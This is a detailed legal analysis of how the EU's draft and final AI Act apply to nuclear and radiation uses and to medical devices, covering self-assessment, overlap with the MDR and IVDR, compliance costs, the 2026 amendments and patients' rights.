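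Two uses were likely exceptions. AI that closed a drinking-water intake when it detected radioactivity could have been a safety component in the supply of water, and AI that sent out emergency crews came under point 5(c). Software that advised a government on whether to evacuate a town fitted neither entry. Annex III also had no entry that fitted artEmis, an EU-funded project whose researchers hope to predict earthquakes weeks or months ahead by using AI to analyse radon, a radioactive gas, in groundwater.

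### Why the provider could assess itself

Even where point 2 applied, no outsider would have checked the AI before its sale or first use. Article 43(2) left the assessment to the provider, which followed three steps in Annex VI:

- check that its quality management system met Article 17
- compare its technical file with the requirements for high-risk AI
- confirm that the design process and the monitoring after sale matched the file

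The draft let providers of high-risk AI systems for infrastructure assess their own systems. They would then declare conformity, apply the CE marking and register the system in the EU's public database. A company selling a mammogram reader, by contrast, would have had to give a notified body access to its training data. The AI Act keeps self-assessment for infrastructure but moves the registration of these systems to national level. Its high-risk rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027.

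The Commission wrote in recital 64 that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the systems in Annex III, so it wanted to limit their role "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) would have let it later require notified bodies to assess infrastructure systems, without a new law.

The argument against requiring an additional certificate is stronger for a nuclear plant. The operator already needs a licence, and a specialised regulator inspects the site and can refuse changes to safety equipment. The safety of an AI controller also depends on the reactor, the backup systems and the operators' training. A notified body that had examined only the software would know little about these, so its certificate might even give false reassurance.

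The operator holds the licence, but the draft's duties fell mainly on the provider, which might be a software company that the nuclear regulator has never visited. The regulator may also lack staff who can examine training data, a shortage that affects notified bodies too. Point 2 applied equally to traffic systems and waterworks, where official supervision is often much lighter. Hospitals are also inspected and subject to radiation law, yet the Commission did not treat this as a reason to let makers of medical AI assess their own systems.

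Self-assessment was defensible for reactors because the nuclear regulator could still demand all the evidence that a notified body would have seen, but the draft did little to help the regulator do so. The European Commission wanted financial supervisors to enforce the AI rules in banks, which they already knew. It proposed no such role for nuclear regulators, although a member state could have chosen to give its own nuclear regulator that role.

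### The Euratom Treaty and the Nuclear Safety Directive

The Commission based the draft on the ordinary EU treaties. If those treaties conflict with the Euratom Treaty, the Euratom Treaty takes precedence under its Article 106a. A rule in the draft therefore could not have overridden a Euratom rule on reactor safety.

Ordinary EU law can apply to nuclear plants. In a 2020 case about British subsidies for the Hinkley Point C power station, the Court of Justice held that the EU's general rules on state aid apply to nuclear energy. By the same reasoning, the draft would probably have applied to AI in a plant wherever Euratom law had no conflicting rule. Euratom law had no rules on training data or automatic logs for AI, so there was little for the draft to conflict with.

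The main Euratom law on nuclear plants is the Nuclear Safety Directive (2009/71/Euratom), which the Council strengthened in 2014 after the Fukushima accident. It gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety, which cannot be delegated, so an operator could not escape its duty by blaming its AI supplier for an accident. Like the Basic Safety Standards Directive, it requires a functionally separate regulator, and it adds a reassessment of each installation's safety at least every ten years. Software can change a lot in ten years, so much would have depended on whether the regulator also treated each significant update as a change to the plant.

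The Nuclear Safety Directive applies to installations such as power plants, research reactors and fuel factories. The Basic Safety Standards Directive covers industrial radiography and workers' doses, and requires, for example, a licence for work with high-activity sealed sources. Neither directive sets specific tests for AI. A radiographer's licence shows that an authority has accepted the arrangements for handling the source, but it is little evidence that AI software can find cracks.

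### What regulators and the Commission have said

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They distinguished uses of AI by the consequences of a failure and by how much the system does without a human, and advised developers to build on established principles of nuclear safety engineering. None of the three works under EU law, and AI has advanced a great deal since, but their approach avoids some of the draft's difficulties, such as its dependence on the meaning of "supply". AI that moved control rods unaided would rank near the top of their scale, and a maintenance tool whose results an engineer checks would rank much lower.

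Later international and European work has focused more on applications than on binding rules. The IAEA held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025, which covered nuclear power for data centres and AI in the nuclear industry. The agency's detailed 2026 guidance on introducing AI safely is for hospitals. The European Commission held an event on AI and nuclear research in Brussels in May 2025 to present projects it had funded, such as El-Peacetolero. The event showed political support for the technology, but it was not a regulator's judgement of its safety.

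The Commission has also reviewed whether the AI Act's high-risk list needs new entries. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026, draws on 547 consultation responses and 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, but does not mention nuclear or radiation uses. This omission is poor evidence that such uses are safe, because the database relies mainly on media reports, and a fault that an operator corrects inside a plant may never reach the press.

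Two suggestions from the consultation would matter for radiation. Several respondents wanted point 2 to include systems that are essential to the reliability of infrastructure, even if they are not safety components, which could cover more maintenance software. Others proposed adding AI that influences emergency measures such as forced evacuations, which could cover radiation monitoring. The Commission left the list unchanged but decided to keep watching both areas. It reviews the individual entries every year but does not have to review the eight area headings until 2 August 2028.

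## Would medical AI have been regulated twice?

Medical device makers agreed that AI needed regulation, but they objected that the MDR and IVDR already provided it and that the draft would make them prove much the same things again in different terms. They raised this objection in the summer of 2021, and legislators were still arguing about it in December 2026.

### The industry's case

In its response of August 2021, MedTech Europe called the device regulations among the strictest in the world and pointed out that they already covered AI. The association accepted that the Commission did not want duplication but expected it anyway, because the proposed Act and the device regulations dealt with the same subjects but differed in detail. In the worst case, a manufacturer would have had to hire two notified bodies and keep two technical files for one product, which could have delayed patients'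 access to it.

That worst case was unlikely under the draft, which provided for one file and one assessment by the device's own notified body. A more likely problem was that a manufacturer's notified body would have no staff qualified to assess AI, and the manufacturer would have to look for another. MedTech Europe also exaggerated slightly when it wrote that any medical device software would count as high-risk AI, because class I software usually needed no notified body.

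Its main point was stronger, because two rules on the same subject can cost money even when one inspector checks both. For instance, Article 9 did not mention benefits to patients, so a company would have had to work out whether one risk analysis could satisfy both laws, and its notified body might have disagreed.

While legislators were negotiating the AI Act, the European Society of Radiology (ESR) signed a joint statement with ten other organisations. These included MedTech Europe; COCIR, which represents makers of imaging and radiotherapy equipment; associations of nurses, urologists and hospital managers; and the patient group Lung Cancer Europe. The signatories wanted the Act to fit with existing European laws, define its terms more clearly, provide a clear framework for data, and work the same way in every member state.

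The coalition was broad, but its demands were general. A nurses' federation can ask for clear definitions without believing that the MDR already deals with AI well enough. The statement is therefore good evidence that people in health care found the draft confusing, but weak evidence that they wanted it to exclude medical devices.

### The same words with different meanings

The table compares four terms in the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) with the same terms in the MDR.

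| Term | 2021 draft | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | Any health professional or lay person who uses a device |
| Risk | No definition | The probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Incident | No definition | A malfunction or decline in performance, including errors in use that the design causes, as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side effects |
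| Serious incident | One that leads or could lead to death, to serious damage to health, property or the environment, or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | One that leads or could lead to death, to a serious deterioration in health (even a temporary one), or to a serious threat to public health |

The most obvious problem was that the two laws defined "user" differently. When a radiologist employed by a hospital reads a scan with AI, the user under the MDR is the radiologist, while the user under the draft was normally the hospital. A manufacturer writing one set of instructions for both laws would have had to address both the radiologist and the hospital, and make clear each time which one it meant.

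Someone who photographs a mole at home with a skin-cancer app is a user under the MDR. Under the draft, that person was not a user because the use was personal, and often nobody else was either. Yet Article 13 required the provider to make the system clear enough for "users" to interpret its output. Read literally, this duty often protected no one when the person reading the output knew least about medicine. A court would probably have found a way around this, but a manufacturer would have preferred not to rely on that.

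The missing definition of "risk" mattered because the draft added risks to fundamental rights to those that providers had to manage. Device engineers rank harms by estimating how often each will occur and how severe it will be. They can do this for a missed tumour or an unnecessary biopsy, but they have no accepted scale for the severity of unequal treatment, and the draft did not supply one.

The draft and the MDR had overlapping but different definitions of a serious incident. If AI in a radiotherapy machine drove the rotating arm into an empty treatment table and wrecked it, this could have been a serious incident under the draft because of the damage to property. Under the MDR, it would have been one only if it could have hurt someone.

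Legislators later removed some of these conflicts with small changes in wording. The final AI Act replaced "user" with "deployer" and defined risk in almost the same words as the MDR. It also changed the definition of a serious incident, but this created a new mismatch. The AI Act's definition now covers only events that lead to harm, while the MDR's still includes events that could have led to harm.

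### What device law left out

The MDR had close counterparts for four of the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, technical documentation, instructions for use, and accuracy and security. Its rules on ergonomics and errors in use partly covered a fifth, human oversight. It lacked close counterparts for the other two, training data and automatic logs, and did not require manufacturers to consider bias or fundamental rights as such.

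An assessor who knows what was in the training data knows which clinical results to ask for. If the data contained almost no women under 50, for example, the assessor can ask for results in that group. A manufacturer could argue that device law makes rules on training data unnecessary, because the choice of data hardly matters if clinical tests show that the software finds cancers reliably. That is reasonable for the kinds of patients who were in the tests, but a company tests its product on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and hospitals may then use it on millions.

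The complaint about duplication was hard to reconcile with high compliance costs, because a duty that a company already fulfils costs little to fulfil again. If the draft was going to be expensive for device makers, it must have either imposed new duties or restated existing ones in terms that conflicted with the MDR. Conflicting terms are a real defect, but legislators can correct them without exempting medical devices. New duties have to be judged on whether they protect patients, even if critics call them duplication.

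### Incident reports as a test

Incident reporting was one area where the Commission foresaw the overlap and tried to divide the work. Article 87 of the MDR requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly deteriorated, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Article 62 of the draft also set a 15-day limit for high-risk AI. Without an exception, manufacturers would have had to report many incidents twice.

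Article 62(3) provided the exception. For AI in medical devices, it limited reports to incidents and malfunctions that breached EU law protecting fundamental rights.

If an update made an AI system that reads mammograms miss a type of tumour, and a woman started treatment a year late as a result, the manufacturer would have reported this only under the MDR. The draft's exception would have avoided a second report in this case.

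Suppose the software finds 90% of cancers in most women but only 70% in an ethnic minority. At a hospital that sees 40 cancers a year, four of them in the minority, it would miss about six of the minority's 20 cancers over five years, compared with about two if it worked equally well for everyone. Few hospitals would notice the difference. If 50 such hospitals sent their final diagnoses to the company that sells the software, the company would see the pattern much sooner, because it would count about 60 missed cancers a year in the minority instead of the expected 20.

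The company might then have had to make both kinds of report. The MDR would have required a report about women whose health had suffered, and the draft could have required another because EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in health care, including practices that look neutral but put a minority at a disadvantage without good reason. The authority receiving the second report would have had to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

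These reports would have had different purposes, so they would not really have been duplicates. They would often have gone to the same agency, because Article 63(3) would have made the authority that polices medical devices also police the AI in them.

One weakness of the exception was that staff who are used to judging injuries would have had 15 days to decide whether a difference in accuracy broke discrimination law, a question lawyers could dispute for years. The answer might have depended on who the disadvantaged patients were. The EU's directive on ethnic discrimination covers health care, but its directive on age discrimination covers only employment. A company that found the same gap between older and younger women could have argued that it had nothing to report under the draft. Legislators kept this division of work in Article 73(10) of the AI Act.

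### What would it have cost?

In the memorandum to the draft, the European Commission estimated what the rules would cost for an average high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would cost the provider about €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying that it had met them would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where the use called for it.

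These figures left out the cost of a new quality management system. The cost study prepared for the Commission estimated that at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The table shows what this would mean for a provider with only one product.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000 | €7,000 |
| Verification | €3,000 | €7,500 |
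| Total without a new quality system | €9,000 | €14,500 |
| Share of a €170,000 product | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Setting up a quality system | €193,000 | €330,000 |
| Total with a new quality system | €202,000 | €344,500 |
| Share of a €170,000 product | 119% | 203% |

The cost therefore depended far more on whether the provider already had a quality system than on anything else. The draft's critics used the higher figures. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the draft, calculated that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could have to spend up to €400,000. This is close to the high estimate for a new quality system plus a year of maintenance. The think tank also calculated that the draft would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

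That September, researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the highest figures applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and that many companies had a quality system.

For medical devices, the researchers were largely right. The MDR requires every manufacturer to have a quality system, so a start-up selling a mammogram reader would have had to pay for one even if the Commission had never proposed the AI Act. The draft would have added data procedures to that system. The €193,000 figure better fits a small company selling recruitment software, which no product law had previously required to have a quality system.

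The lower figures are also doubtful for medicine, because the Commission was describing an average system across all sectors and good medical data are expensive. In an invented example, a company spends €2 million developing a mammogram reader. The Commission's high estimate of €14,500, which includes verification, would be 0.7% of that. But suppose the company responds to the rules on data quality by having three radiologists label each of its 50,000 images instead of two. At one minute per image and €100 an hour, the third radiologist costs about €83,000, which is 4.2% of the development cost and about 12 times the Commission's €7,000 estimate for meeting all the requirements, before verification.

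The share of the €83,000 attributable to the law is debatable. A careful company might have hired the third radiologist anyway, and its software might be better as a result. Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on what companies would have done without the law, which nobody can observe.

Delay could cost more than any of these items. If the same company expects sales of €1 million a year and waits three extra months for an assessor who understands AI, it loses or postpones €250,000 in sales. The Commission's figures per system did not include this. Delay was the device industry's strongest economic argument, but it supports having more assessors and earlier standards, which moving the requirements from one law to another would not provide.

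The estimate for oversight also looks low for a busy department. At €100 an hour, €8,000 a year pays for 80 hours. If checking the AI's marks added ten seconds to each of 50,000 mammograms, it would take 139 hours. But a radiologist who reads faster with AI may save more time than that, and the Commission did not subtract such savings.

### How the dispute returned in 2025

The final AI Act kept medical devices directly under its high-risk rules. To avoid duplication, Article 8(2) let manufacturers fit the tests, reports and documents the Act required into the procedures they already had under device law.

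In June 2025 the MDCG and the European Artificial Intelligence Board published joint guidance on how the AI Act interacts with the MDR and IVDR. In their view, the MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but not expressly those specific to AI, which the AI Act covers. They encouraged manufacturers to integrate the new documents into their existing files and quality systems. This could reduce paperwork, but the industry wanted some legal duties removed, which guidance cannot do.

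In 2021 MedTech Europe had asked legislators to correct the mismatches between the laws. By late 2025 it had gone further and wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the MDR and IVDR alone. According to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, COCIR and the technology association DIGITALEUROPE took this request to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and to the member states' ambassadors. MedTech Europe argued that adding the AI Act to device law "does not raise the bar". That is hard to accept for training data and logs, on which device law had set hardly any requirements.

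The legal mechanism for this was a move within Annex I of the AI Act, which lists product laws and was Annex II in the draft. The high-risk rules apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR. Section B lists the laws for sectors such as cars and aircraft. An AI system in a Section B product is still classed as "high-risk", but Articles 8 to 15 do not apply to it until legislators or the Commission write similar requirements into that sector's laws.

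When the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in November 2025, it left medical devices in Section A and mainly asked for more time. The European Parliament went much further on 26 March 2026 with Amendment 44, which would have abolished Section A and moved every law in it to Section B, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*, a summary by a Portuguese technology institute. Medical Device Network reported that a large majority supported the move. One observer it interviewed welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" before manufacturers saw any benefit.

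The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules. Talks on 28 April failed, as MedTech Europe (2026) recounts, and negotiators reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. Medical devices stayed in Section A. Only the machinery law moved to Section B, a move MedTech Europe attributed to sustained pressure from Germany.

The European Parliament and Council justify that move in the amendment's preamble by citing the specific nature of machinery and the need to simplify the rules. They do not explain why the same reasoning should not apply to an MRI scanner. The Commission must write requirements corresponding to those in the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, so the move changes which law applies to machine makers more than what they have to do. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for medical AI.

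### What the 2026 amendment settled

The most visible change for medical devices was a one-year delay, from August 2027 to August 2028. MedTech Europe described it as a two-year delay, but the August 2026 date applied to the systems listed in Annex III. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that manufacturers would have to comply with both laws, and advised them to build the AI requirements into their existing quality system and device files instead of creating separate ones.

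The amendment adds Article 2(13) to address duplication. It requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, which are detailed rules that supplement a law, by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where manufacturers may be excused from parts of the AI Act. Manufacturers may be excused from a duty only if product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does, and if doing so does not reduce the overall level of protection.

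The Commission may limit only the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which fall mostly on providers. It cannot limit hospitals' duties, which are in Article 26, or the requirements for conformity assessment, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

The Commission has not yet decided which duties to limit, but the two conditions allow a rough forecast:

| Duty in the AI Act | Does device law offer equivalent protection? | Likely result |
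|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Yes for health and safety, no for fundamental rights | Partial limit |
| Training data (Article 10) | No specific rule | No limit |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Largely, except for details of data and development | Partial limit |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12 and 19) | No general rule | No limit |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Only in part, through rules on ergonomics and errors in use | Little or no limit |
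| Quality management (Article 17) | Largely, except for data procedures | Partial limit |

If this forecast is right, manufacturers will be able to drop the duties that add least to their costs, since they already perform those, but will have to keep the expensive ones. That would be the right result if the aim is to remove duplication, but it would disappoint companies that hoped for a lighter law.

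The Parliament and Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by three more. If the Commission adopts the acts on the last permitted day, they may not take effect until February 2028, six months before the rules start. By then a manufacturer will have had to design its product, collect its data and probably apply to a notified body. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two laws are due only a day before the acts.

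Several smaller changes also affect medical AI:

- **Products on both lists.** Software that sorts emergency patients may be a medical device and also appear in Annex III. Its maker now follows only the device procedure, so it does not need two assessments.
- **Tests with real patients.** Makers of medical AI may now use the AI Act's scheme for testing products in real conditions before sale. The MDR's own rules on clinical investigations still apply, so a company that uses the scheme may have to satisfy both.
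- **Supervision.** The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems built on general-purpose models when the same company makes both. Medical devices are an exception and remain with national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** Products that meet the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting those of the AI Act. Device makers gain nothing from this, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

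In the same preamble, legislators claim that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. They list the risks the Act addresses, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks by outsiders. The claim is fair for most of these risks, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(13), which would have no purpose if the two sets of rules did not overlap.

### The reform of the MDR

The deal of May 2026 did not end the dispute, because the European Commission had already proposed a separate reform of device law. It presented the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 16 December 2025, four weeks after proposing to simplify the AI Act. Among many other changes, the reform would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B.

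Sebastian Fischer of the assessor TÜV SÜD told RAPS that device law would take precedence and that the AI requirements would in effect move into Annex I of the MDR and IVDR, which contains their safety and performance requirements. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* is more cautious, explaining that none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply to medical devices unless a Commission act expressly applied them.

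According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, a new Article 5(8) of the MDR would oblige the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it adopts further rules under the regulation. This is a weaker duty than the one now in machinery law, which requires the Commission to write the rules by a deadline. If the Commission does nothing, all the high-risk requirements will apply to medical AI in August 2028 under the current AI Act, whereas under the proposed reform manufacturers would have to follow only the MDR and IVDR, which still lack rules on training data and logs.

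The proposal would keep one safeguard. Gleiss Lutz notes that notified bodies would still have to meet some of the AI Act's conditions, such as those on independence and expertise, when they assess high-risk AI. However, a qualified assessor would be of limited use if there were no requirements for the data to meet.

Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the same reform would lower the risk class of some software, which could take it out of the high-risk group. Medical AI could therefore face fewer outside checks, because one change would remove requirements and the other would remove the assessor.

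For manufacturers, the reform is about more than AI. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), MedTech Europe also asks the EU to join an international programme in which one audit of a company's quality system satisfies several countries' regulators. This would reduce repeated inspections, since auditors from different countries now inspect the same procedures.

Gleiss Lutz concluded after the May deal that the move to Section B would not happen. But on 30 September 2026, as health ministers met in Dublin, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the reform had put the decision back in question. Mathea Essinger, who heads its Brussels office, said the reform must not become a pretext for removing the AI rules for medical devices while legislators cut red tape.

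The Parliament's public health committee approved the reform on 3 December. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband said in response the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

The health ministers agreed on the Council's position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026), a report from Cyprus with a headline about simpler rules. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed parts of the position but objected to lower safety requirements for AI. If the position does lower them, the Council has moved away from its stance in May, when it insisted on keeping medical devices fully under the AI Act.

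The TÜV companies have an interest in the outcome because several of them run notified bodies and earn fees from assessments. Their objection to the AI exemptions still has merit, since the missing rules have not been added to device law. Their suggested alternative, fewer checks and lower costs for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, is less convincing for AI. A good record is weaker evidence about a company's next neural network than about a factory that makes the same hip implant every year, because the new network may have learned from different data and fail on different patients.

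A better compromise would copy the treatment of machinery. The Parliament and Council could move medical devices to Section B, provided that requirements on data, logs, oversight and bias apply under the MDR and IVDR from the same day. Manufacturers would get the single set of rules they have asked for, and notified bodies would still have requirements to test against. The drawback is that companies that have already begun to prepare for the AI Act would face another change of rules.

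The Parliament and Council still have to agree on a common text. They have just under 20 months from the ministers' decision before the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices. A company planning a product for late 2028 cannot know which law will contain its AI requirements, but it would be unwise to assume there will be none. It can document its training data and build in logs now, since both laws would probably require these in some form and they are not easy to add to a finished product.

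## Did the draft protect patients well enough?

In the summer of 2021, data-protection authorities and legal scholars objected that the draft gave patients no rights of their own. The draft did not require a hospital to tell a woman that it had used software to help read her mammogram. It also gave her no right to an explanation of the result, or to complain to the authority that policed the software.

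Under most product-safety law, buyers have no part in a product's conformity assessment. They rely on inspectors to remove dangerous products and on the courts for compensation. But people who buy a kettle choose it themselves and can see when it leaks. Patients rarely choose the software that reads their scans, may not know it exists, and often cannot tell a wrong result from a right one until much later.

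### What patients would have been told

The notice duties in Article 52 applied to chatbots, such as one that books a patient's appointment, and to emotion recognition, systems that sort people by biometric features, and deepfakes. They did not require anyone to tell a patient that software had helped to look for cancer in her mammogram.

Data-protection law filled part of this gap. The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients why it processes their data and on what legal basis, but does not expressly require it to name the software it uses. Patients can also ask for a copy of their data. If the hospital kept the score that the software gave their scan, the copy should include it, but patients would first have to know that the score existed.

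Article 22 of the GDPR provides stronger protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A hospital that makes such decisions must give "meaningful information about the logic involved". This rule does not cover most medical AI, because a doctor makes the final decision. In a credit-scoring case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, the rule might cover a score that determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, but it is debatable whether this affects the woman significantly enough.

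Patients' right to be told about AI varies by country. Sweden's Patient Act entitles patients to information about the available methods of examination and treatment, but it does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether software that reads an image counts as part of a "method". Högberg and Larsson, who study Swedish health care, argue that without meaningful transparency nobody can judge whether the best possible care reaches those who need it most. In France, a bioethics law of August 2021 requires health professionals who use a medical device based on machine learning to make sure that the patient knows about it and about any interpretation it produces.

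If software reads a woman's mammogram, she cannot ask for her score, question it or sue over it unless she knows that the hospital used AI. One can still doubt how much a notice achieves, because hospitals do not tell patients who made the scanner, and a woman who learns about the software may have no alternative.

### What the data-protection authorities wanted

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), adopted on 18 June, they welcomed the draft's risk-based approach but called the absence of any reference to the affected individual a "blind spot". Their demands with most bearing on medicine were:

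- explicit rights and remedies for people subject to AI systems
- notice whenever an organisation uses someone's data to train AI or make a prediction, with a general explanation of how the system works
- compliance with the GDPR as a condition of the CE marking, checked by an outside auditor
- outside assessment of high-risk AI in general
- data-protection authorities as the national supervisors of AI, and a single point of contact for each AI system
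- known flaws and incidents in the public register, along with what providers had done about them

Requiring outside assessment would have changed little for medical devices, since high-risk ones already needed it. Tying the CE marking to the GDPR would have been difficult. EDPB-EDPS itself pointed out that the party responsible for the data is usually the system's user, not its provider. A notified body could check whether a company had lawfully obtained 50,000 scans for training, but not whether every hospital that later bought the software would have a legal basis for using it.

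The data protection authorities wanted to supervise AI because they already enforced the GDPR against AI systems and had experience with fundamental rights. That experience helps little in deciding whether software that finds 88% of cancers is good enough, so the Commission had reason to leave AI in medical devices to the device authorities. A single point of contact would have been more useful to patients, because a woman who suspects that software missed her cancer because of her ethnicity may have complaints about safety, data and discrimination, each for a different agency.

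The European Commission argued briefly in its memorandum that transparency, traceability and strong controls after sale would make effective redress possible for people whose rights an AI system had infringed. The GDPR and discrimination law would continue to apply, and the draft would produce the evidence people needed to use them. This is a reasonable defence of a product law, but it was weakest for medicine, because Article 64(3) let the public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand a provider's documentation only for the systems in Annex III. An equality body investigating medical device software that missed more cancers in an ethnic minority would have had no such right.

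### Who would have set and enforced the rules?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a detailed early legal critique, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) expected CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write harmonised standards, to do the real rule-making. Companies could in theory interpret the law for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and legally safer. Consumer groups have little money or expertise for standards work, and the European Parliament cannot veto the standards.

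Suppose a standards committee lets the sensitivity of cancer-detection software differ by up to five percentage points between ethnic groups. If 100,000 women from a minority attend screening and 600 of them have cancer, the standard would allow the software to miss up to 30 more of those cancers than if it were as sensitive for them as for the majority. A two-point limit would allow up to 12 more. The committee would be deciding how much unequal treatment the law accepts, even though it would record its choice as a technical tolerance.

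The Commission argued that standards are flexible, since engineers can update them faster than legislators can amend a law. The draft also let the Commission write common specifications itself, which would have answered part of the objection, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no sign that it wanted to do so. They also objected that each standard usually costs a few hundred euros to read. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to disclose four harmonised standards, on toys and nickel, because of an overriding public interest in access to the law.

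Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized how authorities would learn about problems. Under the draft, users would report to providers and providers to the market surveillance authority, with no role for patients. The GDPR lets people complain to an authority and go to court if it does nothing, and such complaints have led to some of the most important judgments against technology companies. The draft would have let a manufacturer challenge an order to withdraw its software but given patients no way to challenge a decision to leave it on sale. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered the EU's law on illegal timber a better model. It requires authorities to accept "substantiated concerns" from outside groups and try to follow them up.

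For medical devices, the gap was smaller than they suggested. The MDR requires member states to encourage and enable patients, as well as doctors, to report suspected serious incidents, and the same authority would have policed the AI. But a patient can report an incident only after something has gone wrong, so she could not have used this route to object that a company had tested its software on too few women like her.

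They also thought the Commission's estimate of 1 to 25 extra staff per country was dangerously optimistic. They noted that market surveillance authorities, unlike data-protection authorities, need not be independent of the government. That independence matters in countries where the state also runs the hospitals.

### Could a country have protected patients better?

The Commission wanted to prevent a patchwork of national rules, so recital 1 of the draft barred member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI unless the regulation explicitly authorised it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that, because the draft covered all AI systems, this could stop countries from regulating even those on which the draft imposed no duties. They concluded that the draft might remove more regulation than it added.

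The draft would fairly clearly have prevented a country from requiring an extra clinical trial before a company sold its mammogram reader there, except under narrow exceptions in the EU treaties.

The effect on use was less certain. Oddly, countries might have had more freedom to protect patients from high-risk products than from less risky ones. Article 29(2) preserved the other duties that national law placed on users of high-risk systems, so France could probably have kept its duty to inform patients about software that reads mammograms. No similar clause covered AI outside the high-risk group. If France had required hospitals to tell patients about a program that predicts missed appointments, the program's maker could have argued that EU law did not allow this requirement.

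A hospital could have replied that the EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to member states. That argument makes the warning about deregulation less convincing for hospitals than for, say, social media. But even a country that won in court on that argument would have spent years defending its rule.

### A public register without medical devices

The draft's public database (Articles 51 and 60) covered only the systems listed in Annex III, which included software that dispatches ambulances or helps to decide on disability benefits but not software that looks for cancer. For most systems in the database, providers would also have had to upload the instructions for use, which stated the system's accuracy. A journalist could therefore not have used the database to check the accuracy of software that reads mammograms.

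The Commission explained that the register was for stand-alone systems that mainly affected fundamental rights. Medical devices have their own database, Eudamed, but the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Patients could therefore read about the evidence for software that reads mammograms if a notified body put it in class III, but if the manufacturer successfully argued for class IIb, they would depend on what the company chose to publish. Companies published little about most radiology products.

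Neither database would have warned the public in the way EDPB-EDPS wanted. If doctors in one region had found that a product missed urgent cases, a hospital elsewhere could not have looked this up in the draft's register before buying the product.

### A flawed product in Sweden

*A cautionary tale about the adoption of medical AI in Sweden* (Niemiec, 2023) describes a failure of this kind. Patients filled in a questionnaire called Vårdexpressen ("Healthcare Express") at home or at a health centre, and the software gave the doctor a summary with suggestions for examinations, tests and treatment. Its maker, Vårdinnovation, won contracts in three Swedish regions between 2018 and 2020. In 2019 the European Commission also gave the company a grant of nearly €2 million.

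Doctors raised concerns soon after health centres began testing the product. In one reported case, it overlooked a patient so ill that staff had to send them straight to an emergency ward. Swedish television journalists, helped by former employees, then uncovered irregularities in the procurement, and the region of Skåne ended its collaboration with the company. In April 2022, a court sentenced the chief executive and two local officials to prison for offences that included bribery. The company had also given the Commission false information about the product and the chief executive's qualifications.

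Under the old device law, Vårdexpressen was in the lowest class, so its maker had certified it without any outside check. Niemiec thinks the MDR would probably have put it in a higher class and required a notified body to examine the clinical evidence. The MDR was therefore more likely than the draft AI Act to have stopped the product.

The draft would have added to that examination, because Article 15 required the company to measure and state the software's accuracy. An assessor could then have asked how often it missed urgent cases. Niemiec also mentions the data rules in Article 10, but most of these applied only to software that had learned from data, and Niemiec's paper calls Vårdexpressen only "allegedly" AI-based. If its suggestions came from hand-written rules, the 2021 definition would still have covered it, but the final AI Act might not.

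The reporting duty in Article 29 would have worked badly here because it would have sent the doctors' warnings to a company that was deceiving its customers. The exemption for products already on sale (Article 83) could also have kept Vårdexpressen outside the rules.

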